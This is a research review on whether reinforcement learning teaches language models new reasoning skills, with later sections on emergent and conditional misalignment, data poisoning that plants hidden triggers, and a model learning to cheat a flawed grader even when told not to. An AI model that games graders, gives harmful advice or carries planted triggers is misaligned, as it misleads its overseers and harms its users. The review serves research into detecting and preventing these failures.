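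Yue and colleagues also used the base model to compute the probability of the trained model's responses to two AIME problems. On average, each token in these responses was about as probable as in the responses the base model tends to write. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already within the base model's range. But two problems are a small sample, and an average over a long response would hardly change if training had altered only a few decisive tokens.

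The method can detect a lasting improvement. A Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed clearly ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew. The crossing curves are therefore good evidence that these reinforcement learning runs mostly retuned skills the models already had.

Large numbers of attempts can overstate a base model's ability, but lucky guesses don't explain the main result. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would solve 12 percent of the problems within 128 attempts and 64 percent within 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for five of the six that the researchers could judge on AIME 2024. Base models also caught up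 in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by guessing.

A model can also solve a problem too rarely for its successes to be useful. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, someone without an answer key has no practical way to find the correct response. On a hard graph-coloring task, Wu and colleagues found that a model solved 12 percent of problems in one attempt before reinforcement learning and 96 percent after. Both versions solved every problem within 2,048 attempts, so pass@2048 shows no gain from training, even though only the trained model could solve the problems reliably.

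### Does longer training help?

The curves might cross because most training runs are short. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA tested longer runs in 2025 when they developed ProRL. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* describes their finding that additional training steps could extend the range of problems a model can solve.

ProRL started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It trained this model using GRPO, with changes meant to keep the model exploring. For example, ProRL periodically replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the current model, so the model could keep moving away from where it started.

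Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, later tested the released models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The second version gained 48 questions, 39 of them outside mathematics, and lost 175. The first version still led the starting model on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts tested. On AIME 2024, however, it solved only 25 of 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, while the starting model solved 28. ProRL seems to have brought some new problems within reach, mostly puzzles, while making the models fail on many others that the starting model could solve.

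A model can learn from mathematics problems without such losses. Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same data, separately, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the reinforcement-learning model solved 41 percent and the fine-tuned model 36 percent. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 67 percent, the untrained model 63 percent and the reinforcement-learning model 55 percent.

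*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the two sides are describing different stages of the same process. On this account, early training concentrates on solutions that already work and may narrow the model's range, while prolonged training explores more and widens it. Wu and colleagues followed one run for 300 steps and found only narrowing. The share of OlympiadBench problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 88.0 to 79.7 percent. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the model briefly solved one more question on each than it had at the start, then fell below its starting level. Gains that small could easily be chance.

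Three hundred steps may be too few for the widening to begin. But NVIDIA reports that after thousands of steps, ProRL's gains shrank, and the model stopped improving or began to get worse. NVIDIA's next method samples more attempts per problem instead of only adding steps. Yue and colleagues had tried this on a small scale, going from 8 attempts to 32, which helped slightly but did not stop the base model from overtaking the trained model.

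### Teaching a model to combine functions

Ordinary mathematics tests can't show which parts of a solution a base model already knew. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an invented task whose parts the researchers could control. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated letters and another repeats the whole string, so applying the first and then the second turns "book" into "bok" and then "bokbok".

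The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. The model solved problems with the function's definition in the prompt, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definition removed. After that, prompts included only the functions' names. The model next trained on some of the functions, either singly or in pairs, and the researchers tested it on combinations of the others.

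| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitation of its own successes on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reward on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training with reward on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1 to 15 percent, although the model had never trained on more than two. The base model did not catch up on these harder problems even with more attempts. At five functions, a model trained with reward on both single functions and pairs led it by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Yue and colleagues found no such lead because the base models in that study could already solve most of the test problems.

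The new ability carried over to Countdown, the number game. Yuan and colleagues took a model that had learned the basics of both string functions and Countdown, then used reinforcement learning to train it only on string problems. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems rose from about 17 to 35 percent. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely at the game.

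These results support the joining hypothesis, but the model's errors are also consistent with retuning. Before the second stage, more than half of its responses to three-function problems ignored the nesting and dealt with only one function. After reward on pairs, it never did this, and its most common error was to get a single function wrong. Llama's pretraining data surely included nested functions in code, but the model was then fine-tuned on about 116,000 examples with one function each, which may have taught it to treat every problem as a single function. If so, reward partly restored an older habit. Researchers could test this by telling the model, before the second stage, to work out the innermost function first.

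Other experiments show that models learn to combine skills only if the training problems require it. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reward on separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69 percent on each skill, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required two skills together. Their accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

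The model must also succeed occasionally from the start. *Select and Improve* found that reward did not teach combination from scratch, and describes this as in tension with the string experiment. A difference in difficulty may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could already sometimes solve, and sampled 16 attempts at each. *Select and Improve* began with chains of three to five parts and sampled eight attempts at each, so a model that had never seen a chain may have had no successes to learn from. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used string functions like Yuan's, but first fine-tuned the model on worked combinations. Reinforcement learning then greatly improved the model's accuracy on new combinations.

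Not every result fits this explanation. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) studied models of up to 32 billion parameters that had to write programs by combining basic operations. A few fine-tuning examples that allowed no shortcut taught the models to combine operations, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

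Which combinations a model learns may also depend on their structure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. Training with reward helped models solve problems with more numbers and with tree shapes they had not trained on. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and stayed weak when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)), possibly because a model writes from left to right and must commit to the first number before it works out the rest. If the models had learned a single general skill of combining calculations, their performance should not depend so much on which side the nesting is on.

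### A grammar with checkable steps

The string experiment started from a large pretrained model, so nobody knows how many combinations the model had already seen. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, from University College London, avoids this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on an invented grammar of 20 symbols. Each rule expands a symbol into a string or, in reverse, contracts the string back into the symbol. For example, f can expand to "hl" and b to "fe". The pretraining data contained only random chains of single expansions and contractions.

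The researchers then gave the model long strings to contract into one symbol, with a limit of 256 tokens. A response earned the reward if its steps formed a linked chain that ended in the right symbol, even if some steps broke the grammar's rules. They sorted the problems into five groups by length. In group 1, a solution that applies one rule per step fits within the limit. In group 2 it is one step too long, in group 3 two steps too long, and groups 4 and 5 are even harder. They trained the model only on the first three groups.

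| Attempts by the pretrained model | All problems | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Groups 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.25% | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 13.75% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 17.5% | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% |

Each group had 16 problems. The pretrained model solved 14 of the 80 problems (17.5 percent), ten of them in group 1. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems in the two hardest groups within 16 attempts.

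It did so by compressing its steps. The two rules above contract "hle" to "fe" and then "fe" to "b", but the trained model learned to go straight from "hle" to "b". It also learned to make separate contractions at the same time. For instance, if "ic" contracts to "b", it could turn "hlic" into "fb" in one step. The pretraining data contained neither kind of compressed step.

For several thousand rounds of training, the model mainly got better at single contractions, so a researcher who stopped after 4,000 rounds would have seen it only using its old rules more reliably. Compressed sequences began to spread around round 5,000 and outnumbered single contractions by about round 12,500. Simultaneous contractions became common later. The model discovered new compressed sequences fastest around round 10,000, and by the end, most of those it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

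Rejection fine-tuning, which learns only from successful attempts, improved faster at first and then leveled off. It led the model to try many steps outside the original rules, but fewer of them were valid compressed steps than under GRPO. The model needed to retain the valid steps it found rather than explore more.

Pretraining also mattered. When the researchers varied how strongly the pretraining data favored contractions, models that had rarely seen several in a row never reliably learned to compress them. In one comparison, two pretraining sets contained about the same proportion of contractions, but the contractions often followed each other in only one of them. The model pretrained on the other set later developed far fewer compressed steps. The base model therefore needed some practice applying the rules in sequence, as well as knowing each rule.

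The software cut off every response at 256 tokens, which was too short for a step-by-step solution to the problems in groups 4 and 5. The pretrained model's zeros on those groups therefore show only that it had no practical short method. With a higher token limit, it might have solved some of the problems step by step.

### From symbols to circuits

A compressed step in this grammar is always the same string, so the model could have memorized it. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model. The model had to simplify circuits built from logic gates such as "and", "or" and "exclusive or" (xor), which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The researchers replaced the gates' names with arbitrary tokens and taught the model their meanings by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples removed one gate at a time and never included the compressed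 steps that the researchers later analyzed.

The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fit within 128 tokens. It rarely solved circuits with longer step-by-step solutions, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 in four groups of increasing difficulty, with only 16 attempts per circuit. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid compressed step.

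| Simplification | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not-Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

X and Y can stand for any part of a circuit, and the variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model had not just memorized strings. It even applied one simplification that training never required. In the first three cases, the bracketed expression has the same value whatever Y is, and the model had learned to remove such expressions in one step.

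Qwen3-4B was probably trained on plenty of textbook logic, and fine-tuning may have connected the arbitrary tokens to gates it had already learned. The last row helps rule out the possibility that reward simply gave the model access to that knowledge, because the model never used the rule in that row, a standard law of logic called absorption. Its new simplifications stayed close to those that had earned rewards.

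### Is a compressed step a new skill or a combination?

Reinforcement learning can both retune triggers and build skills, if skill building includes combining old routines into a reusable new one. The model could already perform each contraction in the compressed sequence "hle" to "b", but it had no way to carry out both in a single written step. It went on to use such steps on many problems. Similarly, rats developed a timed sequence between lever presses, probably from movements they could already make.

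Whether a behavior counts as a new skill depends on how large a unit we count. If we count single contractions, reinforcement learning built nothing new, because reward only changed which contractions the model runs together. If we count usable methods for a string that won't fit within the limit, it did build a skill, because the pretrained model had no such method. The circuits are stronger evidence of a new skill, because their compressed step works for any variables and the fine-tuned model never used a compressed step it had not been shown.

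Nothing here supports the creation hypothesis, because compression depended on what the model had practiced in pretraining. The case against pure retuning would be stronger if someone had also looked for a prompt that triggers compression and found none. Telling the fine-tuned Qwen model to skip intermediate gates might have brought out some compressed steps without any reward.

### Training at the edge of competence

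In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tried to explain why experiments have produced conflicting results. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on invented word problems, about animals in a zoo for example, that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. Problems with more operations were harder. The researchers then used GRPO to train copies of the model on different ranges of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which excludes lucky guesses.

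On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy with one attempt but never improved pass@128, whatever problems the model trained on. The pretrained model solved problems with 11 to 14 operations only occasionally, and problems with 15 to 20 almost never. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, however, raised pass@128 in both of these ranges, by up to 42 percent. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which were far beyond the model's ability, worked much less well.

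Zhang and colleagues call the middle range of difficulty the model's edge of competence. The model already earns the reward on easier problems with its existing routines. It fails nearly every attempt at much harder ones, so GRPO has no successes to compare with the failures. In the middle range, the model succeeds often enough to learn, but its existing routines fail often enough that it needs better ones.

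Reinforcement learning needs existing skills to build on, but a small amount of pretraining on them can be enough. In another experiment, nearly all the pretraining problems used one kind of story, and a few very simple ones used another. When the second kind made up 0.1 percent of the data or less, reinforcement learning did not teach the model to solve harder problems of that kind. At 1 percent it did, even for problems with 20 operations. Many of the correct solutions to these harder problems were structured differently from solutions to the first kind, so the model was not just reusing those solutions with new words.

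*Select and Improve* found a similar effect of difficulty, and its design lets us tell retuning from improvement. Each problem involved a chain of arithmetic operations on disguised numbers. The model had to find either the result or, given the result, the starting number. It could reason forward from the start or backward from the end. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model on one method or both, using chains of 2 to 5 operations, and tested them on chains of 6 to 9.

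| Methods in the fine-tuning data | Before reinforcement learning | After training on short chains | After training on long chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods learned within about 40 training steps to use forward reasoning for one kind of problem and backward reasoning for the other. This retuning produced most of the gain. The model got better at the methods themselves more slowly, and only when trained on long chains. The model that knew only backward reasoning went from 39 to 96 percent on problems that asked for the starting number, but it stayed at about 12 percent on the other kind, so reward did not teach it forward reasoning in this experiment.

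The edge of competence explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, and several of their models had trained on fairly easy problems. Yuan and colleagues used functions that no pretraining data could contain, and started with pairs that their model could sometimes solve. The grammar experiment mixed problems that fit within the limit with others that were slightly too long. ProRL's gains were mostly on puzzles and seldom in mathematics. In each case, training extended what the model could do mainly where pretraining had left room for improvement.

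The explanation covers when a model can gain new solutions, but not why ProRL lost so many old ones. It also leaves open whether a gain in pass@128 on longer problems comes from a new method or from more reliable steps, as in the earlier five-step example. The compressed steps are better evidence of a new skill because their form changed as well as their success rate.

### Do the findings hold for larger models?

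The clearest signs of new skills come from small models on invented tasks. Zhang and colleagues used models with 100 million parameters, and the grammar model was also tiny. Comparisons on ordinary benchmarks include models with up to 32 billion parameters and mostly favor retuning. Size alone does not explain this contrast, because the invented tasks, unlike the benchmarks, were also new to the models. Wu and colleagues found that 14-billion-parameter models lost far fewer questions than the small ProRL models, but also gained very few. The training methods differed too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

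A frontier laboratory trains on a much wider range of tasks and can keep supplying harder ones as the model improves. Zhang and colleagues recommend doing this by choosing problems that the current model fails on the first attempt but sometimes solves when given many, and updating the selection during training, because the model may begin to solve problems it previously couldn't. If the results on small models carry over, such training should build more skills than the short runs in most published experiments, but this has to be measured on large models.

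Recent AI proofs of open mathematical problems don't settle whether reinforcement learning builds new skills. No base model could have copied these proofs, since nobody had written them. But a new proof can consist entirely of old routines, and a solution to one problem is not itself a routine.

Successes from such systems are harder to interpret because a laboratory may run many agents for a long time and use a proof checker to discard failures, which amounts to pass@k with a very large k. If a model finds a valid proof once in a million attempts, a system that makes several million attempts will probably succeed. Reinforcement learning might have raised that rate from one in a billion, either by building a new method or by making the model slightly more reliable at each of many familiar steps, and the finished proof would look the same in both cases. Mid-training on worked proofs, demonstrations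 and advice from mathematicians may also have contributed.

A laboratory could separate these contributions by giving its base model the same problems, tools, checker and number of attempts as the trained model. It would also need to search for cues that help the base model, and test separately whether that model can carry out the main steps of the proof. If the base model could carry out the steps but never complete the whole proof, and the trained model also used the same combination of steps in other proofs, reinforcement learning would have built a skill by joining old ones. If neither prompting nor sampling could get the base model to produce one of the essential steps, that would be the first real evidence here for the creation hypothesis.

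## Why do trained behaviors appear in the wrong situations?

Training can give a routine the wrong trigger in two ways, whether the routine is old or new. Suppose an owner rewards a dog for barking at strangers at the gate, and all the strangers happen to wear hats. If the dog also barks at strangers in the park, its trigger is too broad. If it barks at a family member in a hat, it has learned to respond to the hat, an accidental cue that coincided with strangers during training.

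These mistakes need different corrections. Walking the dog in the park without rewarding it for barking should narrow a broad trigger, but may not stop it from using hats as a cue. To correct that, the dog has to meet strangers without hats and family members wearing them. Language models make both kinds of mistake.

### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a personality setting called Nerdy. Choosing it added a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the conversation, for ChatGPT to act as a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as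 other responses.

The investigators compared responses to the same reinforcement learning tasks, looking at those that contained creature words and those that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets, an effect nobody had intended.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins became more common under the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. This is compatible with Nerdy responses containing a large share of the mentions. Suppose the word appears in one Nerdy response in 1,000 and in one other response in 100,000. If training makes it ten times as common everywhere, the rates become one in 100 and one in 10,000. Nerdy responses are still 100 times as likely to contain the word, so the model uses it more often but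 no more selectively.

The habit could then grow through a feedback loop. Developers reuse some of a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so if a model often mentions goblins, the next round of training can include examples that mention them too. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons surprisingly often. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting.

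Reinforcement learning explains why creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, and probably why they spread beyond it during the same training. The later copying from recycled responses is supervised learning. The effects of the two are hard to separate in GPT-5.5, which started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward for creature words and filtered them out of the training data, so a later drop in their use would not show whether the reward or the copying mattered more.

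Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the habit on a small scale with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The trained model mentioned them in 56 percent of responses under that prompt and 39 percent under other prompts. When the training data also included the original model's responses to requests without a system prompt, the rates were 63 and 4 percent. The added examples narrowed the trigger without weakening the habit under the trained prompt.

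### Cues that come with the data

Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many datasets, each meant to teach a different behavior, such as writing code or correcting false claims. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi, et al., 2026) argues that models also learn incidental features of each dataset as cues for the behavior it teaches. In the data for Tülu 3, for example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85 percent of them in a single programming dataset. The trained model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody requested.

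Murray and colleagues built a search program called SURF to find such mistakes. A user describes a failure, such as contradicting someone who is right. A language model then writes roughly 360 prompts, each combining up to five features from a long list, such as "asks for a yes or no answer". The model under test responds, and another model scores each response from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure. Features from the highest-scoring prompts become more likely in the next round. Because SURF searches for failures, its results show that they exist but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

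One of the models Murray and colleagues tested was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked whether 5+8=13, it replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The reply contains the right sum, so poor arithmetic cannot explain the mistake. The model started to contradict the user even though the user's equation was correct. The researchers then tried many wordings of a similar question, 20 times each.

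| Question | Responses denying the sum |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |

They found no clear pattern in the wording, and without Haiku's training data they could not trace the cause. Tülu 3's data are public, so the researchers could investigate further with a second program, TURF. It finds training responses similar to a faulty one and counts which features their prompts share.

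When a user asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 denied that he had. Its training data include about 250 questions of the same form with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, each paired with a response that corrects the premise. The form of the question had become a cue for denial. To test this, the researchers trained new models with different numbers of these examples. The models denied fewer true claims when the researchers removed the examples or added questions of the same form about real inventions. All the models still rejected more than 90 percent of the false claims. So the models could still correct false premises, and the trigger for doing so had improved.

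A harmless habit in Tülu 3 shows that such a cue doesn't have to come from pretraining. The model often ends its solutions to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in 93 percent of the training examples with that format. When Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase from the data and trained new models, those models never used it.

### Misbehavior that standard questions miss

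An accidental cue can also control much more serious behavior. Betley and others found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Mixing harmless data into the training set seemed to prevent it, because the resulting models gave good answers to the standard test questions.

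In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues changed the questions to resemble the harmful part of the training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, such as how to make money quickly or what to do when bored on a road trip. But 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked about making money in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent were when they asked about being bored on a fishing trip.

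This training included no harmful answers about money or boredom. Fish had become a cue for harmful behavior in general, not only for poisonous recipes. This is conditional misalignment, bad behavior that appears only when the input contains cues resembling the training data.

The cue can also be the answer format a prompt requests. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the standard questions with a system prompt that required the answer as a Python string. When 20 percent of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2 percent. Without the Python prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4 and 2.1 percent respectively, even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, so a developer who tested only ordinary questions would have found very little misalignment.

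Harmless training afterward removed most of the conditional misalignment, but not quite all of it. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python prompt, 0.41 percent of its answers were still misaligned. That is about ten times the rate without the prompt, but only about ten answers in 2,400.

### When clean data strengthens a trigger

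In those experiments, harmful data alone made the model misbehave widely, and harmless data limited where it did so. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless data can also bring out a behavior that the harmful data alone did not produce.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up traits from such lists if it starts from the same weights as the model that wrote them, but a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on both sets answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.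 Training on only the first 5,000 lists for the same number of steps did not produce this effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the German lists, the name Michael always occurs together with the number task, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. Training favors the task, because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller change to the model. But the test questions don't involve number lists, so whatever the model has learned about the task does not show. The clean lists include the task without German, which leaves the name as the only cue that predicts it. On a test question that mentions Michael, the regression model predicts that the trained model will show this fraction of the trait:

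L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q × m))

Here n is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q is their similarity, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to change the response to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, the formula gives 3 percent without clean data, 63 percent with 5,000 clean examples and 76 percent with 100,000.

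The researchers chose the constants to show the shape of the curve, so its closeness to the measured 72 percent does not test the regression. A better test is to remove what distinguishes the two kinds of examples. When the researchers did this by deleting all the names, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment. The regression fails in one respect, because another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

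The same thing happened with visible misbehavior. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming a grading rule under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grader. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time under that prompt, close to the untrained model's 4.3 percent. When the poisoned examples made up a fifth of a dataset of the same size, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. A developer who checks each dataset separately could therefore approve two datasets that are harmful when combined.

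### How far does this apply to reinforcement learning?

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Of the cases so far, only the goblin case began with reward. Neither Dubiński and colleagues nor Clarke and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and Murray and colleagues traced Tülu 3's mistakes to its supervised data.

Reinforcement learning does not reliably remove the cues a model has already learned. Murray and colleagues tracked three of Tülu 3's habits through preference tuning and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some grew stronger and some weaker, but they generally remained. In one math dataset, many problems used LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and most solutions called a Python library that Tülu 3 can't run. Even after being rewarded for correct answers to math problems, the final model invented results from that library more often when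 a problem contained LaTeX.

Reward can also create a broad trigger. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, always under the same system prompt. The model learned to cheat on about half of the problems under that prompt, and it cheated just as often, 53.6 percent of the time, under a prompt that forbade cheating.

Trained behaviors may appear in the wrong situations partly because GRPO compares only attempts at the same prompt, which can't show whether a cue in that prompt matters. The model can learn that the cue matters only from other prompts where the behavior scores badly. Supervised training on responses without goblins makes the model less likely to mention them, even in contexts where it never has. Reward can do this directly only if the model sometimes mentions a goblin in those contexts and scores worse for it. A habit can therefore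 spread to other contexts if it doesn't lower the score there. If it does lower the score, it should shrink once it starts to appear. This fits a result in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), where a behavior that earned reward only with a certain cue, and lost reward without it, appeared somewhat with a similar cue and barely elsewhere.

Training on a model's own responses may also weaken accidental triggers. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with supervised training on wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 had generated the wrong answers itself, it later gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time under the system prompt used in training, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had generated them. Under two similar prompts, the misalignment disappeared. But the effect varied between models, and reinforcement learning differs from supervised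 training in other ways too. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to what reinforcement learning would produce, even if the same kinds of mistakes occur.

### Do the mistakes follow a generalization gradient?

If trained behavior follows a generalization gradient, misbehavior should become rarer as prompts differ more from the training prompt. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with the grading rule, 15.7 percent of the trained model's answers were misaligned under the exact training prompt, compared with 9.5 percent under a similar prompt that did not mention gaming the rules and 4.5 percent under an ordinary assistant prompt. The untrained model's rate was about 4 to 5 percent under the first two prompts, so training raised the rate less than half as much under the similar prompt as under the exact one.

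Contrasting examples also narrow the range of cues that trigger a behavior, as an unrewarded color did for Hanson's pigeons. Training on responses without goblins narrowed the goblin trigger, and training on safe recipes confined harmful answers to questions about the sea. If models closely parallel the pigeons, they might even show peak shift, responding most strongly to a cue more exaggerated than the one they were trained on. A researcher could test this by asking the recipe model questions with more references to fish than any training example had.

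Cues also compete in animals. When two cues always appear together and one already predicts the outcome, the animal learns less about the other. Clarke and colleagues point out that the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory of classical conditioning, predicts both this effect and that showing the stronger cue alone, without the outcome, lets the weaker one gain strength. Their clean number lists let the name Michael gain strength in the same way.

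Reinforcement learning produces this competition too, at least in small networks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) rewarded agents for reaching an object, such as a red cross, in a maze, and later let them choose between unfamiliar objects. The agents' choices depended more on shape than on color. When a second round of training used a goal that shared one feature with the first, the shared feature gained influence on the agents' choices, and the new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have. The order of training could therefore change which objects an agent ended up preferring. These agents were not language models, but they learned from reward alone.

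A simple gradient does not explain Haiku's answers well. "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and "Is it true that 2+5=7?" are close in wording and meaning, yet Haiku denied the sum every time for one and never for the other. A gradient depends on what the learner treats as similar, which may differ greatly between a language model and a person. Unless researchers can measure this similarity before they see the results, a gradient can explain almost any pattern of mistakes.

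### Does the model infer a character?

A gradient also can't easily explain why training a model on poisoned recipes leads it to give harmful advice about money. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who secretly puts poison in a recipe is probably malicious, so training on such recipes makes the model more likely to write what a malicious character would write on any subject.

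On this explanation, context can be part of the evidence about which character is writing. Suppose three characters could have written a set of recipes. One is always helpful, one is always malicious, and one is malicious only about fish. The always malicious character poisons half of all its recipes, the fish poisoner poisons half of its fish recipes and no others, and the helpful character almost never poisons any. Suppose also that before training, the model treats the always malicious character as ten times as likely as the fish poisoner. Ten poisoned fish recipes practically rule out the helpful character, and the always malicious one then has a probability of about 91 percent. Now add ten safe recipes without fish. The always malicious character would write ten safe recipes with a probability of only 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000, so its probability falls to about 1 percent. The model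 has learned to be malicious only about fish.

The persona explanation therefore predicts conditional misalignment, as the gradient explanation does. The best evidence for it comes from features inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that steering features that represent misaligned characters can increase or reduce emergent misalignment, which also arises during reinforcement learning on reasoning models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues steered single features in four other models and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 percent without any harmful training. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they found many stories about villains and domination. This fits the retuning hypothesis, because the harmful behavior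 seems to come from pretraining and later training makes it more common.

Nadaf (2026) tested the idea in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* by comparing activations in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as it read the same text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. The difference gave a small set of directions that existed before any harmful training. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to the model before fine-tuning produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the experiment can't show that the model learned a narrow habit and then generalized it through a persona.

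Another of Nadaf's results counts against the persona explanation. If that explanation is right, training on insecure code should cause more misalignment when the model writes the code unasked than when a user requests it for a security course. The first training step pushed the model slightly further toward misaligned answers in the unasked case. But after 375 steps of training on unrequested code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for requested code. These rates are low and come from a single model, so the result doesn't refute the explanation.

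### What would tell the two explanations apart?

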